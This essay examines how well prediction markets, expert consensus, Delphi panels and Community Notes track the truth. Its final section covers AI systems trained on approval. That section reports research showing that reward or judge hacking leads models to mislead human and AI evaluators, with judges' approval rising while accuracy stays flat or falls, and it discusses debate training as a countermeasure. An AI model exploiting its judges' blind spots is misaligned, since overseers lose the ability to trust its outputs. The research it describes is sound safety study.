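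It is also odd that traders passed up so much profit. Buying a contract worth 83 cents for 70 cents would earn 19% within a week, and Le puts Kalshi's average fee at just over one cent per contract. Perhaps, as Le suggests, committed supporters on both sides kept prices near the middle. The evidence is also much weaker than the total of 353 million trades implies, because Kalshi's political trades belong to about 850 separate events. Allowing for this made the margins of error roughly 50 times as wide. About half of the variation Le found between subjects, times and trade sizes was noise. Political prices were still too close to 50 cents after these corrections, but the exact size of the error is uncertain.

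### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that traders had bet more than $1.48 billion on the elections, and that the markets favoured the right party in both chambers but failed to predict a Democratic Senate victory in South Carolina. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate. That figure is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because most American seats are safe and easy to predict.

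Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found that markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign. The markets did better as election day approached and the polls became outdated.

Most of the other early comparisons come from people with a commercial interest. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compares his own model with its rivals. On the eve of the election, his model gave Democrats a 79% chance of winning the Senate, Silver Bulletin gave them 82%, and The Economist's model gave them even odds, while Polymarket and Kalshi priced them at about 76 cents. Morris's model scored better than Kalshi on each of the last 95 days in both chambers, but these are again 95 scores for each of two closely related outcomes.

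Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16 races. Forecasts from the day before the election scored 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better), assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. With a Republican win there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters' advantage came largely from giving Democrats higher chances of winning, for instance in Ohio (85% against 74%) and Michigan (84% against 75%), in a year when Democrats did well nearly everywhere.

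The largest set of races favours the market. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, scored forecasts made the day before the election for 415 House races. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and Silver Bulletin's model 0.0285, where lower is better. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and this calculation treats districts as independent when a national swing affects them all. In 289 of the districts, the two forecasts had almost the same score. Still, the market did at least about as well as a good model in the kind of race where Kalshi had failed two years earlier, when hardly anyone was trading.

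The markets gave Republicans better chances than the models did in 2024, when the Republican won, and better chances than the two best Senate forecasts did in 2026, when Republicans lost. A market with a constant lean towards Republicans would have produced the same pattern without tracking anything. There is some evidence against this explanation. Crane and Strumpf cite work by Eric Zitzewitz, who studied markets from 1880 to 2025 and found that neither left-leaning nor right-leaning candidates were overpriced.

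The year also had some upsets. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), lists elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin in which favourites rated as high as 90% lost. Fortune (2026) adds two American primaries in which candidates priced at about 75% lost. But if markets are well calibrated, about one in four candidates priced at 75% should lose. These examples leave out the favourites who won, so they can't show whether favourites lost more often than their prices implied.

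### Will a published finding replicate?

Elections are a convenient test, but a market on scientific findings is closer to the judgments expert panels make. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first large test in 2015, in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. Psychologists traded contracts that paid out if a new team repeated a published experiment and got a statistically significant result in the same direction. Before trading, they answered a survey about the same studies.

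Of the 41 studies with a result, 16 replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market was right 71% of the time and the survey 58%. Predicting failure every time would have been right 61% of the time, so the survey did worse than that and the market only moderately better. The average price was 55 cents, but only 39% of the studies replicated. Traders could tell stronger studies from weaker ones to some extent, but as a group they were too optimistic about their field.

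Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 13 (62%) replicated. This time the traders were right about the overall rate, with an average price of 63 cents, and they correctly predicted the outcomes of 18 of the 21 individual studies. The survey was similarly accurate on both measures.

Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) combined these two projects with two others, for a total of 103 findings. The markets were right about 75 of them (73%) and the surveys about 68 (66%). Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, and average survey answers had one of 0.56. So the markets did only slightly better than a survey of the same people. The comparison may also overstate the markets' advantage, since participants answered the survey first and then had up to two weeks to look into the studies and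 watch the price. A second survey after that time might have done as well as the markets.

The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried to do this on a much larger scale, with forecasts for about 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. It was not feasible to replicate them all, so the market could reward traders only for the small share that were later tested. A separate SCORE team used discussion groups that followed the IDEA protocol. In a 2024 paper, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues compared such groups' judgements with the results of 29 new replications of claims from COVID-19 preprints. Experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than the market had on older findings, though claims from a new field are probably harder to judge.

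### Markets against polls of forecasters

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a cleaner comparison than the replication projects, which asked the same people twice. As part of the Good Judgment Project, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities directly, alone or in teams, on 261 world events over two years. The traders used play money and competed for a place on a leaderboard.

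In both years, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities, the most basic version of the independent average. But when the researchers combined the teams' forecasts using the project's usual weighting and extremizing, the teams beat the market. Their lead was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

A market automatically reweights people and discounts old opinions, while a simple mean does neither. Once statisticians made the same adjustments when averaging the stated probabilities, the market had no advantage left. Large sums of real money might have attracted better-informed traders than play money did. A market can also start without past scores, which careful averaging needs to set the weights.

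### Manipulation, thin trading and distant events

A trader can spend money to push a market's price away from the true probability, at least briefly. If an event has a 60% chance of happening and a manipulator pushes the price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens to 75 cents, better-informed traders can sell at that price and expect to make 15 cents per contract. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra for raising the price. This did not make the price less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the manipulation in their own trades.

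This defence fails if no other traders are watching the market. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later, though it had partly faded. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and more trading.

Many political markets are thinly traded. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races and found $133 million in bets by August, or about $18,000 per market on average. One per cent of the accounts controlled 68% of the trading. This concentration is harmless if those accounts belong to the best-informed traders, but in a small market one mistaken or dishonest trader could set the price.

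Distant events create a different problem, because a trader's money is tied up until the result. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents to her today, and one that pays in 2100 is worth about 5 cents. The exchange can fix this by paying interest on stakes, but traders would still lack feedback. Bad traders lose money and influence when markets settle within a few months, but if a market takes 70 years to settle, nobody finds out who they are until then. Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if humanity becomes extinct.

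### Questions that only opinion can settle

A prediction market needs someone to decide which bets won. In 2025, Polymarket's traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news organisations called a suit. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, the holders of a separate digital token vote on it, and they voted that he had not worn one. By then, traders could profit more from predicting that vote than from judging whether the outfit was a suit.

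The same thing happens with any contract that pays out on a later opinion. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an expert panel, after a year of study, approves of a certain medical policy in 2040, and it trades at 70 cents. Erin thinks the policy is wrong but that the panel has an 80% chance of approving of it, so she buys. Her own view of the policy affects the price only if she thinks the panel will come to share it.

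Such a market could be a good way to forecast what a well-informed panel would conclude. Its price would also be evidence about the policy itself, to the extent that the panel tracks the truth. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a related idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2023), rewarding forecasters for predicting the judgments of another group of skilled forecasters. In one experiment, people rewarded this way were as accurate as people rewarded for being right. This is encouraging, but the researchers could establish it only because their test questions had known answers.

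If the panel in 2040 is going to make a mistake, the market gives traders no reason to correct it. A trader who foresees the mistake makes money by betting on it, and her trades move the price further from the truth.

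## Professional consensus checked by later evidence

A profession can work on a question for decades, with laboratories, journals and rivals looking for mistakes, so its discussion is longer and better informed than any panel's. In physics and medicine, researchers later found better evidence on some questions that had seemed settled.

### The speed of light

In the 1920s, physicists in different countries used inconsistent values for the fundamental constants. Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, reviewed the literature, corrected other people's results and recommended a single value for each constant. Bokulich and Bocchi describe this project in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, which also gives the first value in the table below. The other values come from Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022). The last column compares each value with the exact speed of light listed by the Particle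 Data Group (2026), 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

| Year | Source | Speed of light (km/s) | Error (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 ± 4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1942 | **Birge's recommendation** | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
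| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |
| 1957 | Official value | 299,792.5 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |

Birge's recommendation was off by four times its stated uncertainty. If that uncertainty is a standard deviation, as Isaac treats it, an error this large should happen about once in 25,000 tries. The recommendation was also further from the truth than Michelson's result from 15 years earlier, although physicists had made thousands of new observations since.

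The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 agreed suspiciously well. Given their stated uncertainties, independent results would fall this close together only about 1% of the time. In 1957, Birge also noticed that eight results, from six investigators using four methods, had agreed about twice as well as they should have, and all were wrong in the same direction.

Birge's explanation was that a precise experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value, because the equipment has many faults. The investigator looks for the faults until the result is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" he wrote. The investigator doesn't have to cheat, since each fault he removes may be real, but the faults that push the result towards the accepted value stay in.

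The 1935 experiment produced almost 3,000 readings, most of them near 299,774 but many far from it. Birge had contributed to the problem by treating the scattered readings as bad data and calculating the uncertainty of ±6 from the others. According to Isaac, the standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3, which would have made the true value unsurprising.

The correction to the speed of light came partly from people who were using radar to measure distances. In the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the official speed gave systematically wrong distances. A higher value removed most of the error. In the United States, Carl Aslakson found that his radar land surveys disagreed with distances measured on the ground. After checking his equipment and calculations, he worked out the speed that would make the distances agree. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army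 Map Service had separately analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s.

Even then, the professional consensus took a few years to change. A survey published in January 1951 recommended a value between the old results and the new ones. By 1953, the physicists who maintained the list of constants had dropped every measurement made before Aslakson's.

### How often physicists miss by this much

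Physicists have often understated the uncertainty of their measurements, and the speed of light was an extreme case. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared older measurements of physical constants with later, better ones. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the later values fell outside a range that should have contained 98% of them. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share outside the range was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%. The stated uncertainties of recommended values shrank with every revision, but a new value often lay outside the range given for the old one.

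*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each with other measurements of the same quantity. If errors followed a normal distribution, two results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in about six in ten million comparisons. They did so in 2.0% of comparisons in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 7.8% for fundamental constants. The last figure covers only seven constants, and much of it is due to the gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

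Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agreed better than results published further apart, as we would expect from Birge's explanation. In studies where several laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer, 12% of comparisons differed by more than five times the uncertainty. Some of these differences were due to carelessness (one laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352, give or take less than one, when the true value was about 31). These studies also cover different subjects from the physics data, such as food contamination. But the comparison with the physics data suggests that physicists' results would agree less if physicists didn't know what to expect.

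One advantage of physics is that its measurements improve quickly. Bailey found that uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics typically halve every 15 years, and those for the fundamental constants shrink about twice as fast. Physicists therefore soon have measurements precise enough to expose a wrong value. In medicine, a new study is usually less precise than the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many patients.

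### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats. According to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*, doctors were optimistic through the 1980s that these drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving patients one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo. The trial randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment was having the effect doctors expected. The comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo involved 1,498 patients, and the researchers stopped it early because so many patients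 on the drugs were dying. *The Role of Infarct Border Zone Remodelling in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that 7.7% of patients on the two drugs died or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 3.0% on placebo.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this from their own practice. At these rates, a doctor who gave the drugs to 20 patients would see one or two of them die or have a cardiac arrest, instead of one or none. Heart patients do sometimes die, so nothing would look wrong, and doctors would see the drug working on every heart trace. A longer discussion among cardiologists would have pooled thousands of these encouraging observations and left everyone more confident. Idealizing the cardiologists by giving them every published fact and unlimited time would not have been enough, because the information they needed did not exist until somebody ran the trial.

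The trial produced a new consensus, which some cardiologists now think went too far. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that guidelines then advised against a whole class of drugs, including one the trial had not tested, in patients with heart diseases it had not studied. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* also questions whether the evidence justifies such a broad restriction. The critics may be right, but showing it would take another large trial.

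### Counting medical reversals

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez et al., 2019) looked for similar cases in 3,017 trials from three leading journals, most of them published between 2003 and 2017. It reports 396 reversals, in which a randomised trial found an established treatment or test no better than an older or lesser one.

They report this as 13% of the trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which nobody had yet agreed on. Among the 1,644 that tested established practices, the reversal rate was 24%. An earlier review by some of the same researchers, covering one of the journals from 2001 to 2010, found that 146 of 363 tests of established practices (40%) reversed the practice and 138 (38%) reaffirmed it.

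Researchers choose which practices to test, so neither 24% nor 40% is the share of medical consensus that is wrong. For example, a profession might have 1,000 practices, 100 of which don't work. If researchers test the 150 that look most doubtful, and these include 60 of the 100 failures, they will report that 40% of the tested practices failed, four times the true share of 10%. Journal editors then select again when they decide which trials to publish.

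Some of the reversals may also be mistaken. A trial counted as negative if it failed to show a benefit on its main measure, and trials often miss real benefits. If all 1,644 practices had worked and each trial had had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, about 330 trials would still have come out negative. In fact 415 did, and the researchers removed 19 of these because systematic reviews contradicted them. Of the remaining 396 reversals, systematic reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, while the other 78 had no systematic review. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the rate from 24% to 13%.

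A better denominator is every recommendation in a set of guidelines, whether or not anyone later tested it. Mark Neuman and colleagues tracked 619 of the strongest recommendations in 11 American cardiology guidelines. According to Internal Medicine World Report, the next editions kept 495 of them (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and omitted 67 (11%). Recommendations based on several randomised trials lasted best, with about 90% kept, compared with about 74% of those based on opinion or customary practice.

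This study has the opposite weakness. It counts every recommendation but judges each one by the next committee's opinion, and a committee may keep a wrong recommendation because nobody has tested it. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found few reversals in its own field and says one possible reason is that researchers rarely test the recommendations, most of which rest on weak evidence. It also cites evidence that specialist societies tend to keep recommending their own practices after trials have contradicted them.

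Many strong recommendations are open to such errors because they lack the best evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of nearly 11,000 recommendations, 49% were in the strongest class, but only 14% had the best grade of evidence and 46% rested on expert opinion. So at least seven in ten of the strongest recommendations lacked the best evidence. The proportion of all recommendations with the best evidence did not grow over the 12 years.

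No study has both a complete list of what a profession agreed on and a strong test of each item. Researchers could get closer by picking recommendations at random and testing them in large trials, but this would be expensive, and doctors might refuse to withhold treatments they believe in.

### Consensus statements and their panels

Medical organisations increasingly publish the agreed opinion of a panel when trials are lacking. *The Rise of Consensus* (Sander, Boukouvalas and Housman, 2026), a conference abstract from a consultancy, counted 3,955 publications in 2025 that used Delphi or other consensus methods, 11% more than in 2024. The count includes guidelines and evidence reviews, so the number of pure consensus statements is smaller. The abstract presents these methods as a way to address subjects with insufficient evidence, which also means that few of the statements will soon be tested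 against strong evidence.

In a 2014 review of 100 Delphi studies, Ivan Diamond and colleagues found that the most common definition of consensus was a percentage of panel members in agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Such a threshold measures agreement rather than accuracy, and a statement may fail in the first round and pass in the third.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. In 2022, *Nature* published a Delphi consensus on ending COVID-19 as a public health threat, in which 386 experts endorsed 41 statements and 57 recommendations. Four chairs picked a core group of 40, most of whom they knew well, and the core group proposed the other members. In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (2024), Kepp, Ioannidis and colleagues searched the membership lists of groups that had campaigned to eliminate the virus. They found at least 14 of the 40 core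 members, and 73 of the 367 panellists whose names were public. Only two of the 73 had disclosed their membership.

Suppose the 40 core members vote on a statement that needs 75% support, or 30 votes. If all 14 campaigners vote for it, it needs only 16 of the other 26 members, or 62%. In the wider panel, where campaigners are a smaller share, it needs 69% of the others. The campaigners could therefore decide a close vote, but they could not produce near-unanimity among people who disagreed.

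The choice of questions may matter more than the votes. Kepp and colleagues note that the statements and recommendations never mention lockdowns, learning loss, poverty or trade-offs. A panellist can agree with every sentence of such a document and still think it leaves out the main costs. The process did not include a systematic review of the evidence, which could have brought up these subjects. Kepp and colleagues also cite research suggesting that consensus methods without such a review are three to five times as likely to give misleading advice.

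The critics' evidence shows how the chairs chose the panel, but not that any of the recommendations were wrong. They estimate that members of these groups made up less than 1% of scientists who published on COVID-19, and call 35% of the core group extreme. That comparison is a little unfair, since many more scientists may have shared the campaigners' views without joining a group. The critics have allegiances too. Five of the 66 declare that they signed the Great Barrington Declaration, which opposed lockdowns. Few experts could have studied the pandemic for two years without forming an opinion about it.

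An idealized panel would face the same difficulty. Someone has to choose its members and questions, and more time, information and discussion may not correct the bias from a lopsided choice.

### Surveys of the distant future

Since 1971, Japan has run Delphi surveys about every five years, asking large numbers of experts when particular technologies will arrive. Reviewers who checked the early surveys about two decades later judged that roughly two thirds of the developments had happened at least in part, though only a minority had happened in full.

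There is little to compare this record with, though it sounds good for forecasts over 20 years. The organisers chose developments that already seemed feasible, so somebody who predicted that all of them would happen would have scored just as well. The reviewers also had a lot of discretion in deciding what counted as "in part". Showing that the Delphi procedure helped would require scoring the experts' first answers separately from their revised ones. More expertise may not help either. In an Austrian survey of the same kind, Gunther Tichy found in 2004 that the people who rated their own expertise highest were also the most optimistic about when innovations would arrive.

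### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with one-sided panels by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide. Instead, as Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at the company (then Twitter) explained in 2022, an algorithm splits each rating into parts:

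rating = average + rater's generosity + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant) + note's helpfulness

The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the ratings, so nobody has to answer questions about politics. It publishes a note if the last term is at least about 0.4.

Suppose that 90 raters lean one way and 10 lean the other, and that the average rating for all notes is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 90 people in the larger camp find one note helpful and nobody in the smaller camp does. The algorithm puts the difference between the camps down to slant. The midpoint between them is 0.5, so the note's helpfulness is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and it stays unpublished, despite having 90% support. Another note has the support of 70% of each camp. Its helpfulness is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and it appears. (The real algorithm makes further adjustments, such as shrinking its estimates for notes with few ratings.)

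The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccination. In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked a sample of 205 notes on that subject and judged 97.5% entirely accurate.

But X had published fewer than 10% of the 1.7 million notes that users wrote up to March 2025, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had proposed accurate notes. On 209 of them (74%), ordinary users saw no note. Requiring opponents to agree before a note is published will tend to block notes on the subjects that divide them most.

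It is also unclear how much the rule itself contributes to accuracy. To find out, researchers would also have to check a sample of the unpublished notes. If 95% of all the proposed notes on vaccines were accurate, publishing notes at random would have done almost as well. The rule also does not filter out mistakes that both camps make.

### When the dissenters were wrong

A list of expert consensus failures makes consensus look less reliable than it is, because nobody publishes a list of the times when most experts were right and a few were wrong.

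In 2011, physicists with the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Geneva to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Bailey mentions this as a result with apparently overwhelming statistical support that did not survive to publication. Most physicists doubted it from the start, with good reason. In 1987, detectors had recorded neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away. At the speed OPERA reported, those neutrinos would have arrived four years before the light. They arrived a few hours before it, as expected, because light takes longer to escape an exploding star. The OPERA team later found a loose cable, and other detectors measured neutrinos from Geneva travelling at the speed of light.

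The consensus that HIV causes AIDS passed a similar test. The biologist Peter Duesberg argued from 1987 that the virus was harmless. If he had been right, drugs that block the virus should not have kept patients alive. From 1996, combinations of these drugs sharply reduced deaths, as the virus theory had predicted. The theory behind the heart drugs was equally plausible, but it failed when researchers counted deaths. South Africa's government took the dissenters seriously and delayed treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 lives were lost because of the delay.

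Forecasts of global warming have taken the longest to test. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007 against the warming that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did once the researchers adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The projections came from individual models, not a panel, but the results support the view that most climate scientists had come to share.

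In all three cases, the accepted view made predictions that could have failed, and at least some of the evidence came from sources that were unlikely to share an error. For example, OPERA's loose cable could not have affected the supernova detectors. The consensus on the speed of light seemed to have similar support from four different methods with independent equipment, but their errors were not independent because the experimenters all knew what answer to expect.

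Isaac discusses blind analysis, a remedy that physicists now use. In one version, software adds a secret number to the result and removes it only after the researchers have finished looking for faults. They can't stop looking when the result matches the accepted value, because they can't tell when it does. Members of a Delphi panel are similarly protected in the first round, but only until they see the group's answers.

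## Systems trained to win approval

An AI system's answers can change to suit its judges, whereas the speed of light stayed the same whatever physicists believed about it. Developers who train a system on people's approval keep adjusting it in whatever direction raises approval. Better answers raise it, but so do mistakes that judges miss. A judge who is accurate on ordinary answers may therefore do badly on the answers this training produces.

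### Why the most approved answer is overrated

Suppose a judge's approval of an answer equals the answer's quality plus the judge's error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal curve averages 2.51, so the most approved of 100 answers scores an average of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average. The judge's errors average zero across all answers, but she overrates the most approved one by about 1.8 points on average, because overrated answers are more likely to get the highest approval.

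Choosing by approval is still worthwhile here. The winner's quality is about 1.8, compared with 0 for an answer picked at random and 2.5 for the answer a perfect judge would choose. When the list of answers is longer, the winner is better, even though the judge overrates it by more.

This depends on the judge's errors following a normal curve, which makes errors of ten points practically impossible. Suppose the judge also has a blind spot for a feature, found in one answer in 1,000, that adds 10 points to her approval and nothing to quality. These are the averages for the most approved answer.

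| Answers to choose from | Approval | Quality | Approval with the blind spot | Quality with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With the blind spot, quality rises and then falls while approval keeps rising. The problem would be hard to detect by testing ordinary answers, because the correlation between approval and quality is 0.69 with the blind spot and 0.71 without it. If errors have no upper limit and their frequency falls slowly enough as their size increases, the winner's quality eventually falls back to the average.

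*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design's quality by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This is a stricter standard than judges' average accuracy, which most debate experiments report.

Training repeatedly reinforces answers that score well, so, like picking the top-scoring answer from a list, it tends to favor answers that exploit a judge's blind spots. When the score rises without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure, researchers call it reward hacking, or judge hacking if a judge supplies the score.

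### More approval, no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback has this effect on people, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they trained one stand-in on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they used a simple check that agreed with human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.63).

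They then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 programming students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer was produced before or after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong verdicts overall |
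|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the second kind of reading training, people did worse than chance. The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone, and the models had trained only against the stand-ins, yet the effect carried over to people.

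Training on true correctness did make the models more correct, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault was in the approval signal, not the training method. However, these models were small by today's standards, and people were already wrong about 30% to 40% of the time before training. Better judges would have given the models fewer errors to exploit.

Later experiments mostly replaced the human judges with AI models, which makes long training runs affordable. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied models that train on their own verdicts and found that when a judge has been shown an answer, its verdict does not reliably track whether the answer is correct.

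### How fast and how far

It would be useful to predict how soon a judge will fail. This might depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the system in training, or on the judge alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations by training two small language models on school mathematics problems against eight AI judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer.

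Approval of answers to new problems rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, while accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. With the worst judge, approval rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the best judge, approval of the same model's answers rose from 47% to 58% while accuracy stayed at 33%.

Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger one gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no clear gain. The judges therefore can't be the reason the smaller model failed to improve, though they can be the reason it collapsed to 2%.

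Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less in the end (a correlation of −0.69). The gap in ability between judge and model did not seem to determine how soon the judge was fooled. In one comparison that Wang had chosen beforehand, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations of judge and model are too few to test formally which of the two explanations is better. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so we can learn little from the experiment about people overseeing systems much more capable than themselves.

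A better judge also reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The best judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 47% towards the end of training.

### Training against an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained opponent can keep a judge accurate. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. A Gemini model solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. In the debate version, the first model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's approval of the solution fell. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

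Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge.

The two-point gain in accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On a task without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop. A method whose accuracy stays at its peak is therefore much safer than one whose accuracy later falls.

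Some of that stability may have come from gentler training, since the debate version's learning rate was a quarter as high and only half of its training went into solving problems. The comparison also rests on only four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run on the true answers.

The critic often pointed out real gaps in solutions, but it also learned to exploit the judge. The researchers had to limit the length of its critiques, because in early runs without a limit it won almost every time. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded for doing the opposite. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those early runs. They don't mind if the critic is dishonest, because developers would discard it after training and keep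 only the solver. But they worry that the length limit also prevents it from explaining subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss another team's concurrent experiment, which used easier problems and gave the solver less room to reason. The solver became more accurate, but the critic also got better at exploiting the judge, which rejected more and more correct solutions. Both can happen because training depends on comparisons between solutions. Even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, the solver still learns something as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often.

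Kenton and colleagues also tested a critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whichever it was. This critic improved only slowly, although one rewarded for classifying solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well. So much of the difficulty was in getting the judge to recognise the truth when someone presented it, which is one of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a demonstrable answer.

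### What would narrow the gap

Idealizing a judge can make her errors rarer or smaller, and the effects are very different. Take the earlier judge, who overrates one answer in 1,000 by 10 points. If more careful judging makes such answers ten times rarer, a list of 10,000 answers is as likely to include one as a list of 1,000 was before. The system has to search longer but reaches the same result, at least until the search becomes longer than anyone is willing to run. If instead someone explains the flaw to the judge and she overrates such answers by only 2 points, they rarely win even on a list of 1,000, and the winner's quality stays close to 2.3. This narrows the gap between approval and quality.

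Giving the judge more time should remove careless slips. If it halves the typical size of the judge's ordinary errors, the most approved of 100 answers has a quality of 2.2 instead of 1.8. It is less clear whether extra time also removes blind spots. In Wen and colleagues' study, programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes. This doesn't show what would happen if they had a whole day per program.

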